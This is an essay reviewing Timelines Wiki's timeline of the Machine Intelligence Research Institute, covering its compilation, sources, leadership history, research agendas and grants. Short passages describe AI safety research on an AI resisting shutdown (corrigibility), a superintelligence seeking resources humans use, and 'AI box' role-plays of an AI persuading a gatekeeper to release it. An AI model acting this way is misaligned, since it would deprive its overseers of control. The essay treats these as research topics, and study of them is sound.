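# Issa Rice's Timeline of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

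## What the timeline is and how it was compiled

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, the effort to keep very capable AI systems from doing serious harm. MIRI's *AI risk* page places it in Berkeley, California. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name on 30 January 2013. The founders wanted to build a Friendly AI, a superhuman AI designed to have goals good for humans. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, which covers the whole field, describes the aim as shifting between 2000 and 2012 from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. By 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was describing MIRI's work as technical research to reduce the risks of advanced AI,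 and acknowledging that Open Philanthropy's staff and others had found that work challenging to assess.

Timelines Wiki also has a page on the institute alone, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It is mostly one long table of dated events, from Yudkowsky's birth in 1979 to June 2024, with some smaller tables and charts around it. The details below describe the page as it stood in September 2024, the month of its latest citations. Work on it continued that autumn, so later copies will differ.

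### Authors, editors and money

Issa Rice wrote the first version of the timeline in 2017. Rice also hosts Timelines Wiki, although another contributor, Sebastian Sanchez, probably wrote most of the timelines on it, according to *Portfolio of Issa Rice*. Rice recommends compiling a timeline as a first step into an unfamiliar subject, because the writer can find events in any order and still arrange them into a history. Rice also had a personal stake in this subject. The portfolio lists AI safety as Rice's main interest, and Rice built AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, partly to decide whether to work in it.

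Judging from the footnotes, Rice was collecting sources by 1 June 2017. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists the page as Rice (2017), *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, dated 30 June 2017. A working note from 6 July lists the years that still had few events, including 2007, which had only one (the 2024 copy has seven). The page began circulating publicly on 14 July, and the timeline has a row for that event.

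Nearly every footnote ends with the date on which an editor looked up the source, so a reader can roughly tell when each part of the page was written. Most sources for events up to the middle of 2017 carry dates from June and July of that year, and smaller batches are dated from 2018 to 2021. In May 2022 an editor contacted Amy Willey Labenz, a former chief operating officer of the Singularity Institute. Four rows about Labenz's career there cite this personal communication, which readers cannot look up. For events from December 2021 onwards, all the retrieval dates fall between April and September 2024.

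An editor called Hith extended the page in 2024. Vipul Naik (2024) reviewed the results on 30 September and 8 December in *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the wiki's discussion page for the timeline, and criticized some of the tone and content. In the December review, Naik mentions what Hith could still do in the "remaining time", which suggests that the job had a fixed end. Rice's commits in Git, a program that tracks changes to files, are a better starting point than the wiki's revision history for finding out exactly who changed what before then. The revision history shows only large jumps because Rice preferred to edit on a local machine and upload in bulk.

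Near the foot of the page is a one-line note that funding information is available, with no payer or sum. Naik has paid Rice for work on several subjects and publishes the payments in a public ledger, with hours, rates and links to the finished work. One part of it, *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik*, lists four tasks between 2017 and 2025, worth $404.10 in all, with Rice as the worker and Naik as the payer. The timeline is not among them. For one task, on another of Naik's projects, Rice began coding on 15 July 2017, the day after the timeline went public, and earned $300 for about five and a half working days. Naik was paying Rice in the month the timeline appeared and is the obvious sponsor to suspect, but these entries don't establish that Naik paid for the timeline.

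MIRI also had an older tie to Naik, having once sponsored work by him before he reviewed the timeline. The page's to-do items include Naik's remark that "the work I did with Luke would no longer be sponsored by MIRI", because the research agenda had narrowed to mathematics. Luke is Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015. Nothing on the page suggests that MIRI was involved in making the timeline.

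### The parts of the page

The timeline opens with a notice that its focused coverage ends in November 2021, followed by some sample questions, which the editors call experimental. A reader can answer some of them from the rows, such as which Singularity Summits (its yearly conferences from 2006 to 2012) the institute hosted. The editors list others as difficult or impossible to answer from the current version, such as when the investor Peter Thiel made a big donation. That list is partly out of date, since a row for the winter of 2005–2006 covers a fundraiser in which Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000.

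The big-picture table comes next. It divides the history into eight overlapping periods, half of them defined by who ran the institute. The last period is still labeled "2015–present".

The full timeline comes next, with about 220 rows in four columns: year, month and date, event type, and details. Readers can sort by any column. Sorting by event type groups all the Staff or Workshop rows, for example. Some labels are more specific to the institute, such as "AI box", which covers Yudkowsky's role-plays of an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Quite a few rows have no label, including the one for the 2013 name change, so a reader who relies on sorting by event type will miss some events.

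Below the rows is a table of yearly Google Scholar results for the phrase "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", which an editor compiled on 1 October 2021. The count rises from 6 in 2012 to 29 in 2013, 128 in 2017 and 138 in 2020. Much of the jump in 2013 must come from the new name, since the table has no column for "Singularity Institute". The table also includes 28 results from before 2013, when the institute did not yet have that name; presumably Google Scholar had misdated some later documents. The table is therefore a fair guide to attention after the renaming but close to useless for earlier years. Three charts accompany it, showing Google searches, mentions in books, and views of the Wikipedia article under its successive titles.

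Next comes a to-do list, which shows what the compilers knew was missing. They had not worked out how to cover publications, and they wanted something on the futurist Ray Kurzweil and on the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Another item reads "who is Tyler Emerson?" Emerson led the institute for some five years and has his own period in the big-picture table. The page ends with 266 footnotes, many of which quote a passage from the source as well as linking to it, so that some of the evidence survives if the link stops working.

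### One row and its sources

The row for 27 July 2000 is a fair example of the better entries. It covers the institute's founding, but its event type is Mission because it also includes the institute's first official statement of purpose: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The wording comes from Form 990, the yearly return on which a US tax-exempt organisation states its purpose and finances. According to the row, the institute kept this mission through 2006 and changed it in 2007.

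Two footnotes support it. Footnote 16 cites the return for 2000, pointing to page 3 for the mission, and quotes its statement that the organisation "was incorporated in July 2000" and had no earlier financial history. Footnote 17 quotes an old "About" page from the institute's website, which gives the exact day and the names of the three founders. According to the page, Georgia law governed the corporation and individual donors were its only source of funds.

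The month of the founding thus comes from a tax filing, and the day and the founders' names come from the institute's own account. That account was probably also written after the founding, in the spring of 2001 or later, because it describes the institute as federally tax-exempt, and another row dates the announcement of that status to 8 April 2001. None of this gives much reason to doubt the date. The claim about the following years has less support. The founding row cites the return for 2000 and the row for the changed mission cites the return for 2007, but neither cites the returns in between.

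### The wiki's written rules

The form of that row follows conventions that the wiki's editors have written down for all their timelines. Timelines Wiki's *Detail construction for full timeline in timelines* asks for the present tense, with "would" for anything that happened after the event. Readers should be able to understand each row without consulting its sources, the other rows or Wikipedia. Since they may sort the table by any column, writers should never refer to a neighbouring row by its position. Writers should also identify people briefly, explain why the event mattered, and add what came of it, especially if the outcome has no row of its own.

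The sourcing standard is that readers should be able to verify each concrete fact from the references, and writers should always try to cite the primary source. The editors admit that this is harder for summaries of what happened later, because there is often no single event to write about. The founding row is weakest in its summary of what happened later.

They also ask for balance when a source is promotional. Their example is a page of quotations recommending GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on GiveWell's own site. One quotation is from the book *Half the Sky*. The wiki's editors learned from reviews that the book also recommended Charity Navigator, an evaluator GiveWell had criticised, and they advise writers to mention both recommendations. This advice matters for the timeline because so many of its sources are the institute's own news pages, blog posts and newsletters.

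Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* covers which events deserve a row. Editors should start to think about stopping at 300 rows, and 500 is a soft upper bound, partly because of how much a person can take in and partly because of what browsers and the wiki software can handle. The timeline is well below both numbers. The editors also want "firsts" too small for an organisation to put in its own history, such as a first website or mailing list, and they rely more than official histories do on what people were writing on blogs and mailing lists at the time. The timeline reflects both practices, with rows for the first archived copy of the institute's website (14 September 2000), the first version of its Wikipedia article (14 April 2004) and the day in June 2011 when singularity.org, a domain the institute later used, showed only a registrar's placeholder. It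 also has a row for *Zendegi*, a 2010 novel by Greg Egan that includes a thinly disguised Singularity Institute.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* gives further advice, on the story that emerges when someone reads the rows in order. Using the institute as an example, it says that a timeline can include events from before an organisation existed if they explain why it came into being. It considers some of Yudkowsky's earlier life and thinking useful background because he was critical to the founding. Nine rows predate the founding, and nearly all of them concern Yudkowsky's birth, writings or mailing lists.

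These rules are all general. Some may also be newer than the timeline, since the inclusion page cites a $50 million threshold for grants in the wiki's Gates Foundation timeline "as of August 30, 2022", five years after Rice's first version. By the end of 2024, nobody had written criteria specifically for the institute's timeline. Naik asked for them in September and again in December, noting that the AI safety timeline already had its own, and suggested starting from the editors' existing practice. Until someone writes them, no stated rule explains why one workshop, hire or blog post has a row and another does not.

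### Org Watch and the Donations List Website

The editors leave out some events because two other websites cover them better. Org Watch, which grew out of Rice's AI Watch, tracks organisations and is meant to list everyone who joins or leaves them. The Donations List Website, which Naik created and Rice helped to program, is meant to do the same for donations. Timelines Wiki uses the institute as an example of how to divide events among the three sites. The timeline should include only relatively important staff changes, and only donations that were large enough to affect the institute or notable for another reason, such as the donor's published reasoning. One person's comment about applying for jobs at several organisations, including MIRI, belongs on Org Watch. A blog post about where the staff of the charity evaluator ACE were giving in 2017 appears on the Donations List Website's page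 for MIRI because of a single sentence, but it doesn't qualify for the timeline either.

So the absence of a hire or gift from the timeline is weak evidence that it did not happen. The two databases are the natural next place to look, but they are not independent checks, since the same two people built them.

### Who cites it

The EA Forum's topic page on MIRI lists the timeline. The forum is a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. An earlier version of the page credited Rice alone, but an editor later changed the credit to "Rice, Issa et al." and added that the timeline had been "updated 19 June 2022". Pablo Stafforini's bibliography still lists Rice as the only author. The same person may well have written both listings, since both give 30 June 2017 as the original date and one of the forum page's editors signs as Pablo.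 The timeline also appears in Rice's portfolio and as a worked example in the wiki's guidance. Nobody cites it in any of these places as evidence for a particular fact. The forum's editors instead cite the institute's old "About" page for its founding in 2000.

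## Tracing the institute's names, aims and leaders

One of the sample questions at the top of the timeline is how the institute's explicit mission changed over the years. To answer it, the timeline suggests sorting the table by event type and reading the rows labelled Mission. Each of the four rows is based on the purpose the institute gave in a Form 990.

### Aims

| Return cited | Years of use, according to the row | Stated purpose |
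|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2000–2006 | Create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI |
| 2007 | 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and support research and a research community |
| 2010 | 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support research and a research community, and otherwise make humanity more likely to survive future technology |
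| 2013 | 2013–2015 | Ensure that creating smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, publicity, advice and, "as necessary", building one |

The institute's stated aim changed gradually, though the first and last statements alone look like a reversal, from building a superhuman AI to making sure that things go well whoever builds it. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that can handle the full range of problems people can, first appears in 2007. That year Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, became the Singularity Institute's director of research. He stepped down in 2010, the year the statement shifted towards theory. The timeline doesn't connect these events, but Goertzel's arrival and departure may explain some of the wording.

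Survival first appears in the statements in 2010. Building an AI is never dropped entirely, and is still listed in 2013, though last and only if needed. Outsiders also continued to see the institute as planning to build an AI. Holden Karnofsky (2012), co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described it as seeking to develop AI, and a theory of how to make it Friendly, before anyone else could develop AI.

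The Mission rows stop at 2015, probably because nobody has looked for newer returns since 8 July 2017. An editor looked up the returns for 2007, 2010 and 2013 that day, when the 2015 return may well have been the latest available. Later changes of aim are under other labels, so a reader who sorts by Mission will miss them. MIRI's updated mission in January 2024 is labelled Strategy, and its May 2024 plan to persuade major powers to halt frontier AI development is labelled Publication. The wording also needs checking, since in the 2013 row MIRI advises "leasers", presumably a slip for "leaders".

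The rows are less helpful for dating when the institute began to see AI as a danger. One row, with no event type, places Yudkowsky's "naturalistic awakening", the realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, sometime in 2000–2003. The row cites three pages on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009, including his own later account. A common short history of the institute dates the change to 2005. It says that the founders wanted to speed up AI, Yudkowsky grew worried, and the institute turned to managing risks when it began operating in Silicon Valley that year. The timeline's row for the move from Atlanta to the Bay Area on 2 February 2005 mentions no change of purpose.

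The word "Friendly" in the 2000 return seems to point to an earlier date than either, since an AI that needs to be designed to be Friendly might otherwise not be. But the institute can hardly have filed a return for 2000 before the year ended, so the wording may date from some months after the founding, and Yudkowsky's plans were changing quickly in those months. On 1 September 2000, five weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the essay "The Plan to Singularity" as obsolete, partly because of "fundamental shifts in AI strategy". Concern about risk did not end the plan to build AI. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still telling a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers".

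These dates can all be right, because they mark separate changes in one founder's beliefs, the institute's work and the wording of its tax returns. The timeline suggests that the institute turned to risk gradually, over about a decade, so it is a poor source for dating the change to a single year.

### Names and web addresses

The Singularity Institute held its last Singularity Summit on 13–14 October 2012. Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology, then announced that it had bought the conference. The timeline lists this announcement under 6 December, although the press release it cites is dated 9 December. On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name.

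The row for the Summit's sale omits that the Singularity Institute also sold its own name and web domain, which largely explains why it needed a new name eight weeks later. The row for the renaming gives no reason and cites only the institute's own announcement. The big-picture table mentions the renaming before the sale, so a reader who looks only there may get the order wrong. The sale row does include the view of a supporter, Joshua Fox, who wrote on LessWrong that the Summit "was always off-topic" for the Singularity Institute.

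The institute used the web address singinst.org from 2000. By July 2011 singularity.org redirected to a page of frequently asked questions on that site, and by February 2012 to the site itself. In the second half of June 2012 the institute moved to a new website at singularity.org and redirected singinst.org there. It began using its present address, intelligence.org, between 11 and 28 February 2013. For some months singularity.org redirected to the new address, but by 4 August 2013 Singularity University was running it. A link to singularity.org in a document from 2012 may therefore lead to another organisation's site today.

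Most of these dates come from the Wayback Machine, an archive that saves copies of web pages at irregular intervals. Many Domain rows therefore give a range of dates or the phrase "at least during this period". These ranges are more trustworthy than a single guessed day.

The timeline's editors were less careful with the institute's name. Nearly every row uses "MIRI", including those for 2001 and 2004, when no organisation had that name. Three footnotes also cite pages from January to May 2012, at least eight months before the renaming, with "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" in their titles. These pages are two progress reports and the second part of a question-and-answer session with Luke Muehlhauser. The first part, which the editors cite from LessWrong, still has "Singularity Institute" in its title. The most likely explanation is that MIRI replaced the old name across its own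 website, and the editors copied the titles as they found them years later.

Quotations of rows from before 2013 should restore the old name. Searches for material from those years should include "Singularity Institute", "SIAI", "SI" and "SingInst", which were all in use at the time. The relabelling on MIRI's website may explain some of the 28 results from before 2013 in the Google Scholar table.

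### Leaders up to 2021

The timeline names no head of the institute for its first three and a half years. Yudkowsky discussed the need for an executive director in the April 2003 update, and the Singularity Institute announced Tyler Emerson's appointment to the role on 4 March 2004. The compilers ask who Emerson was, and a footnote to that row gives a partial answer. It quotes the announcement, in which the institute describes Emerson's focus as nonprofit management, marketing, fundraising, leadership and planning. The big-picture table credits Emerson's tenure with the first Summit, the move to the Bay Area and Peter Thiel's support. Emerson left in early 2009.

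Of the institute's leaders, Michael Vassar, who took over as president, gets the least coverage in the timeline. The entry in the big-picture table has only a title and the years 2009–2012, with the details column left blank. Karnofsky (2011), a set of notes from an interview with Jasen Murray and others at the Singularity Institute, helps fill the gap. When Karnofsky asked them to list everything the institute was doing, the first item was Vassar's idea for a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the academic literature on popular but poorly understood subjects such as diet. The timeline's row for this interview mentions the group but not Vassar, which hides a connection to his later work. He left in 2012 to found MetaMed, a company that sold reviews of the medical literature to individual patients, which is a rather similar idea.

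Muehlhauser went from intern in April 2011 to research fellow in September and executive director in November. For some months the institute had both a president and an executive director, and the timeline doesn't show how the two jobs were related. According to the timeline, Muehlhauser announced a move to Open Philanthropy on 6 May 2015. MIRI's newsletter gives the new employer as GiveWell, but this is probably the same job, since Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell.

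The timeline dates Nate Soares's start as executive director to 3–4 June 2015, which is slightly wrong. Muehlhauser (2015), in *June 2015 Newsletter*, told supporters that Soares would take over on 1 June, with the board's unanimous support. Soares (2015), in *Introductions*, also expected to start "on Monday morning", and 1 June was a Monday. The timeline cites a LessWrong copy of that introduction, dated 3 June in the footnote. An editor seems to have used the date of the post without checking it against the text. Soares had worked as a MIRI research fellow for a little over a year, and he remained executive director until the leadership changed in 2023.

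### Did Muehlhauser turn the institute around?

The boldest judgement in the big-picture table is that Muehlhauser "would be credited with significantly turning MIRI around", making it more professional and improving its reputation among donors. Three footnotes support it.

One leads to Soares's introduction, *Taking the reins at MIRI*, in which he wrote that MIRI had "improved greatly under Luke's guidance" and that Muehlhauser and the management team had spent about a year tightening its daily operations. Soares was the new director thanking his predecessor, who was staying on as a close adviser, and he wrote nothing about MIRI's reputation with donors.

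Another cites a comment by Muehlhauser, apparently the one in the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's critique of May 2012. Muehlhauser argued there that the institute was going through "comprehensive changes" for the better. Muehlhauser also shared the credit, adding that things had been improving before September 2011. Amy Willey Labenz, who joined the staff in December 2009, was largely responsible for such improvements as consolidating the bank accounts and having three or four people check them regularly. (The footnote has its own problem: its retrieval date is 15 July 2012, five years before the timeline existed, presumably a slip for 2017.)

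The remaining footnote cites a November 2014 comment by Halfwitz on *Breaking the vicious cycle*, a post in which the blogger Alexander Kruel tried to end a long quarrel with MIRI. Halfwitz called MIRI "a very different organization" from the one Kruel had first criticised, with "a highly competent CEO". Muehlhauser replied that it would be fairer to call him a "non-natural CEO" who worked hard and learned fast but made many mistakes for lack of experience.

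The table's claim rests on the accounts of the man himself, his successor and a pseudonymous writer. The discussion that the editors were already citing contains better evidence. In it, Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the institute and that the people who were supposed to run it had not succeeded either. Muehlhauser recalled that he phoned the institute's advisers when he became executive director, and most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. He wrote that several of the reforms came straight out of a beginner's handbook on running nonprofits. These are still insiders' accounts, but founders rarely volunteer one so unflattering.

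Outsiders also offered some praise. When Muehlhauser left, Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, wrote on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a partner organisation, that he had "done an awesome job", though a farewell from a friendly organisation is weak evidence. Karnofsky's opinion counts for more because he was a critic who was advising donors not to give to the institute. He thought the new executive director and development director were "a step forward" in their interest in transparency, though they were too new to judge. The evidence makes it likely that the institute became better run under Muehlhauser, but it would take other sources to establish how much of that was his doing and whether donors noticed.

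### Karnofsky's critique and the replies

The timeline's two-sentence row for the critique itself, dated 11 May 2012, records that Karnofsky published a post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, but does not include the reasons.

Karnofsky made three objections to the institute's case for its work. The first was that an AGI built to maximise a "Friendly" utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is, would still be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the argument for its safety, Karnofsky put the chance of a disaster above 90%. The argument could contain a mistake, the formula could leave out something that matters, or the AI could have a flawed picture of the world. By the institute's own reasoning, even a small error like these would probably be catastrophic, and there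 would have been no experiments to reveal it beforehand.

The second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Karnofsky called a program like Google Maps a tool, because it works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the best action itself. Nearly all existing software can run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected that an AGI could too. People could use a tool AGI to test ideas about Friendliness before relying on them, and it might make all earlier work on the subject obsolete. The third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, above all a sudden jump to AGI. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Karnofsky therefore thought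 the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be to raise the risk of human extinction by encouraging people to build agents.

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements, making little effort to test itself through objective achievements, and believing in its own superior rationality without good evidence. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or its theory. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, equal to 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it. Donors who cared about human extinction could instead put money in a fund for future grants. GiveWell's other staff agreed with not recommending the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

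The institute conceded much of the organisational criticism. Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. In a full reply that July, he accepted that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its leaders had at times run it irrationally. He defended the staff's use of time, arguing that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, so the institute had first built a community that could supply both. He also rejected the claim about specific assumptions, because experts on Friendliness would keep asking which research was likely to stay relevant however AI developed.

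Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools and conceded very little. He argued that displaying a plan is less harmless than it sounds, because the program must still work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search an enormous number of plans and explain a result that people may be unable to check. Each step can go wrong. For instance, a program meant to give users accurate beliefs might favour gloomy forecasts that come true because people act on them. Designing a safe tool would therefore take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. Yudkowsky added that leading AI researchers had not proposed tools as the obvious answer either, so failing to discuss them was not negligent.

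This is a good reply to anyone who thinks tools are safe by definition, but Karnofsky had claimed only that they were much safer than agents and easier to test. After reading the replies, Karnofsky still thought the institute's approach was more dangerous. Karnofsky now thought most of the disagreement on the other points was about how broad the institute's mission should be. Donors can more easily hold a narrow research project to account than an organisation that aims to reduce AI risk in general, partly by building a community, so Karnofsky wanted stronger evidence that the institute's people were exceptional.

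No row covers this exchange, but parts of it appear in footnotes elsewhere in the timeline. Muehlhauser's July reply is a source for the row on the theft. A footnote on Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson quotes Yudkowsky calling the critique "the second attempt to mount informed criticism of SIAI". The row on Muehlhauser's internship cites a comment from the same discussion, in which Muehlhauser remembers that, having seen the institute from the inside, he felt uncomfortable asking people to donate.

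The timeline's coverage of Karnofsky also starts late. Its first row about him is the February 2011 interview, but GiveWell (2010) had already written in June of that year that the institute was not a "strong opportunity for a donor to accomplish good". The row for his critique also omits the outcome, although the wiki's rules call for it. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which began making grants to MIRI in 2016.

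## Tracing the institute's research and money

The timeline's rows largely support Karnofsky's complaint that the institute's staff worked mostly on things other than AI. From 2005 until the first mathematics workshop in November 2012, they show the Singularity Institute running conferences, helping to start LessWrong and taking on interns, but they list only one project to build an AI. MIRI described the period similarly in its January 2024 strategy update, writing that from about 2006 to 2012 it had mainly tried to establish communities concerned with reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) and with solving problems in general.

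### Early designs for an AI

The institute's first research programme was to design the superhuman AI itself. Yudkowsky's "Coding a Transhuman AI", first published in 1998, was a plan for building one, and "Creating Friendly AI", finished in June 2001, was about how to make its goals benevolent. In July 2001 the Singularity Institute formally began developing Flare, a programming language meant to help with writing the AI. It cancelled Flare in 2003, but the timeline gives no day or reason. According to MIRI's 2024 update, the institute turned to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, at around the same time. The two changes may be connected, but the timeline doesn't establish a link.

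"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) was Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed, rather than simply obey people's present wishes. The timeline dates the paper to around May because the paper gives that month. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that it should not become badly out of date until late June, "when I plant [sic] to have an unexpected insight". The Singularity Institute announced the paper on its website on 16 August.

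The only AI project of the later 2000s was OpenCog, an open-source attempt at AGI that Goertzel directed from 2008. The Singularity Institute provided a grant, Goertzel's company Novamente donated a large body of code, and Google's Summer of Code paid for 11 interns that summer. According to the row, Goertzel stepped down after Emerson left and the institute put less emphasis on OpenCog. The row cites Goertzel's blog post "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", so he and the institute evidently also disagreed about the dangers of AI, which the row omits.

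### Mathematics and machine learning

In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. The best-known result was "Logical Induction", a paper MIRI released in September 2016. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so it has no good way to describe uncertainty about an unproved theorem. MIRI's *Our Team* describes the paper as a highly general method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. The method treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no bettor with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

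MIRI had also announced a second line of work that July, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", on how to align AI systems built with techniques like those already in use. A year later it said it would put relatively little work into this for the time being. According to the timeline, this was because Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left and Andrew Critch was on leave. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) adds that the change also reflected the arrival of four full-time researchers: Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. A reader who saw only the timeline's explanation would think the research team was shrinking.

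### The missing agenda

The most serious omission in the timeline's coverage of research is "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", which MIRI published in 2014. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, calls it MIRI's first research agenda and describes its problems as one of the main research priorities from then on. The timeline has no row for it, so a reader would take the machine-learning agenda to be MIRI's first.

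*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), which Open Philanthropy hosts, argues that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have an incentive to acquire resources that humans are using. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand such agents mathematically before anyone built one. Simple models treat an agent as separate from its environment, but a real agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. MIRI later called this set of problems embedded agency, and the timeline has a row for a 2018 series of posts by that name.

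"Corrigibility" (2015), which MIRI's staff page lists among Soares's main works, is also missing. A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it or switch it off. This is hard to arrange because an AI can't pursue its goal once it is switched off, which gives an AI with almost any goal a reason to avoid it. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because it might then try to get itself shut down. Soares lists early statements of this problem among MIRI's contributions to the field.

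Some rows mention the agent foundations work, including those on the launch of an online forum for it in November 2014 and the team's departure in June 2024. But the timeline doesn't explain what the team was trying to do until the row about its departure. The compilers' to-do list shows that they never settled how to cover publications, yet they gave a Publication row to the first chapter of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. They had a decent reason, since several of MIRI's larger donors first heard of MIRI through the story, but the research agenda had at least as good a claim to a row.

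### Research behind closed doors

MIRI began pursuing another set of research directions in 2017, and in November 2018 it announced that most of its results would be nondisclosed-by-default. The timeline's row on that announcement is accurate but omits the few technical details MIRI gave, the reasons for the policy, and its drawbacks.

Soares wrote that the researchers were looking for new foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent, as an alternative to gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which engineers train neural networks. The researchers built software to test ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. That gives some context for the timeline's row on the hiring of Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer who was allowed to keep publishing openly.

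The main argument for secrecy was that nobody could tell in advance which insights would help others build more powerful AI. Soares explained that MIRI did not know whether its results would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation without making computers faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to judge an idea's safety before voicing it. Soares expected secrecy to have "substantial" drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get outside feedback and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting.

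The policy limits what any timeline built from public sources can show. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) warned that its published work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. It named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as the two most interesting public projects of that year, but only Cartesian frames has a row in the timeline. Cartesian frames is a way of thinking about agents in which the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one divides up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner considers.

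The same update is the source for the timeline's row of 21 December 2020, which mentions slow progress on the 2017 directions and a need to change course. The row understates what Soares wrote. He said the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some of the staff were leaving, and MIRI's research leaders were no more hopeful about most of the approaches that other groups were trying. The big-picture table omits this episode because it covers everything since 2013 with a single "change of focus", although MIRI treats 2017–2020 as a separate period when it divides up its own history.

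### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy limited its first general grant to MIRI, in 2016, to $500,000 because it was unconvinced of MIRI's approach relative to others and found the research hard to evaluate, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*. In July 2017 Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, published the case for MIRI's mathematical work along with reasons for finding other approaches more promising. Three months later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

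The timeline gives two reasons for this increase. A machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding had reviewed "Logical Induction" very favourably. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so another one to MIRI would look less like an outsized endorsement. A committee that also decided grants for other effective altruism organisations set the next two grants at $2,112,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020.

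These four general grants add up to $14,066,250. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, contributed about $1.46 million of that as part of the 2020 grant. The total is out of date because the timeline's editors looked up the 2019 grant in September of that year, and Open Philanthropy added money to it in November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* now lists that grant as $2,652,500, which brings the total to $14,606,250.

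The timeline also lacks a separate grant of $150,000, which Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates to June 2018. (Good Ventures is the foundation that usually pays for Open Philanthropy's grants.) Open Philanthropy says the grant was meant to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety, with MIRI giving them stipends and guidance for three to six months while they retrained. Much of the money was therefore meant to pass through MIRI to other people, which makes the omission less serious. Including the grant brings the total to $14,756,250, in line with the "over $14.7 million" that EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives as of July 2022.

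### Fundraisers and large gifts

The timeline shows the amount raised by MIRI's year-end fundraisers falling from $2.5 million in 2017 to $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. The figures are about right. MIRI (2017) reported $2,504,625 from 358 donors for 2017, including matching funds it still expected to receive, and MIRI (2018) showed $946,981 for 2018. The timeline's slightly higher 2018 figure comes from *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*, where Ó Riain (2019) warned that the total could still change.

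The fall had several possible causes, though, and MIRI did not know how much each mattered. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $763,970 of the 2017 total, or nearly a third. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, results tended to depend on one to four large donors a year, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000. Ethereum's currency, ether, was also worth much less than in 2017. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the nondisclosure policy or could not judge research they could not read, which was one of the drawbacks Soares had predicted.

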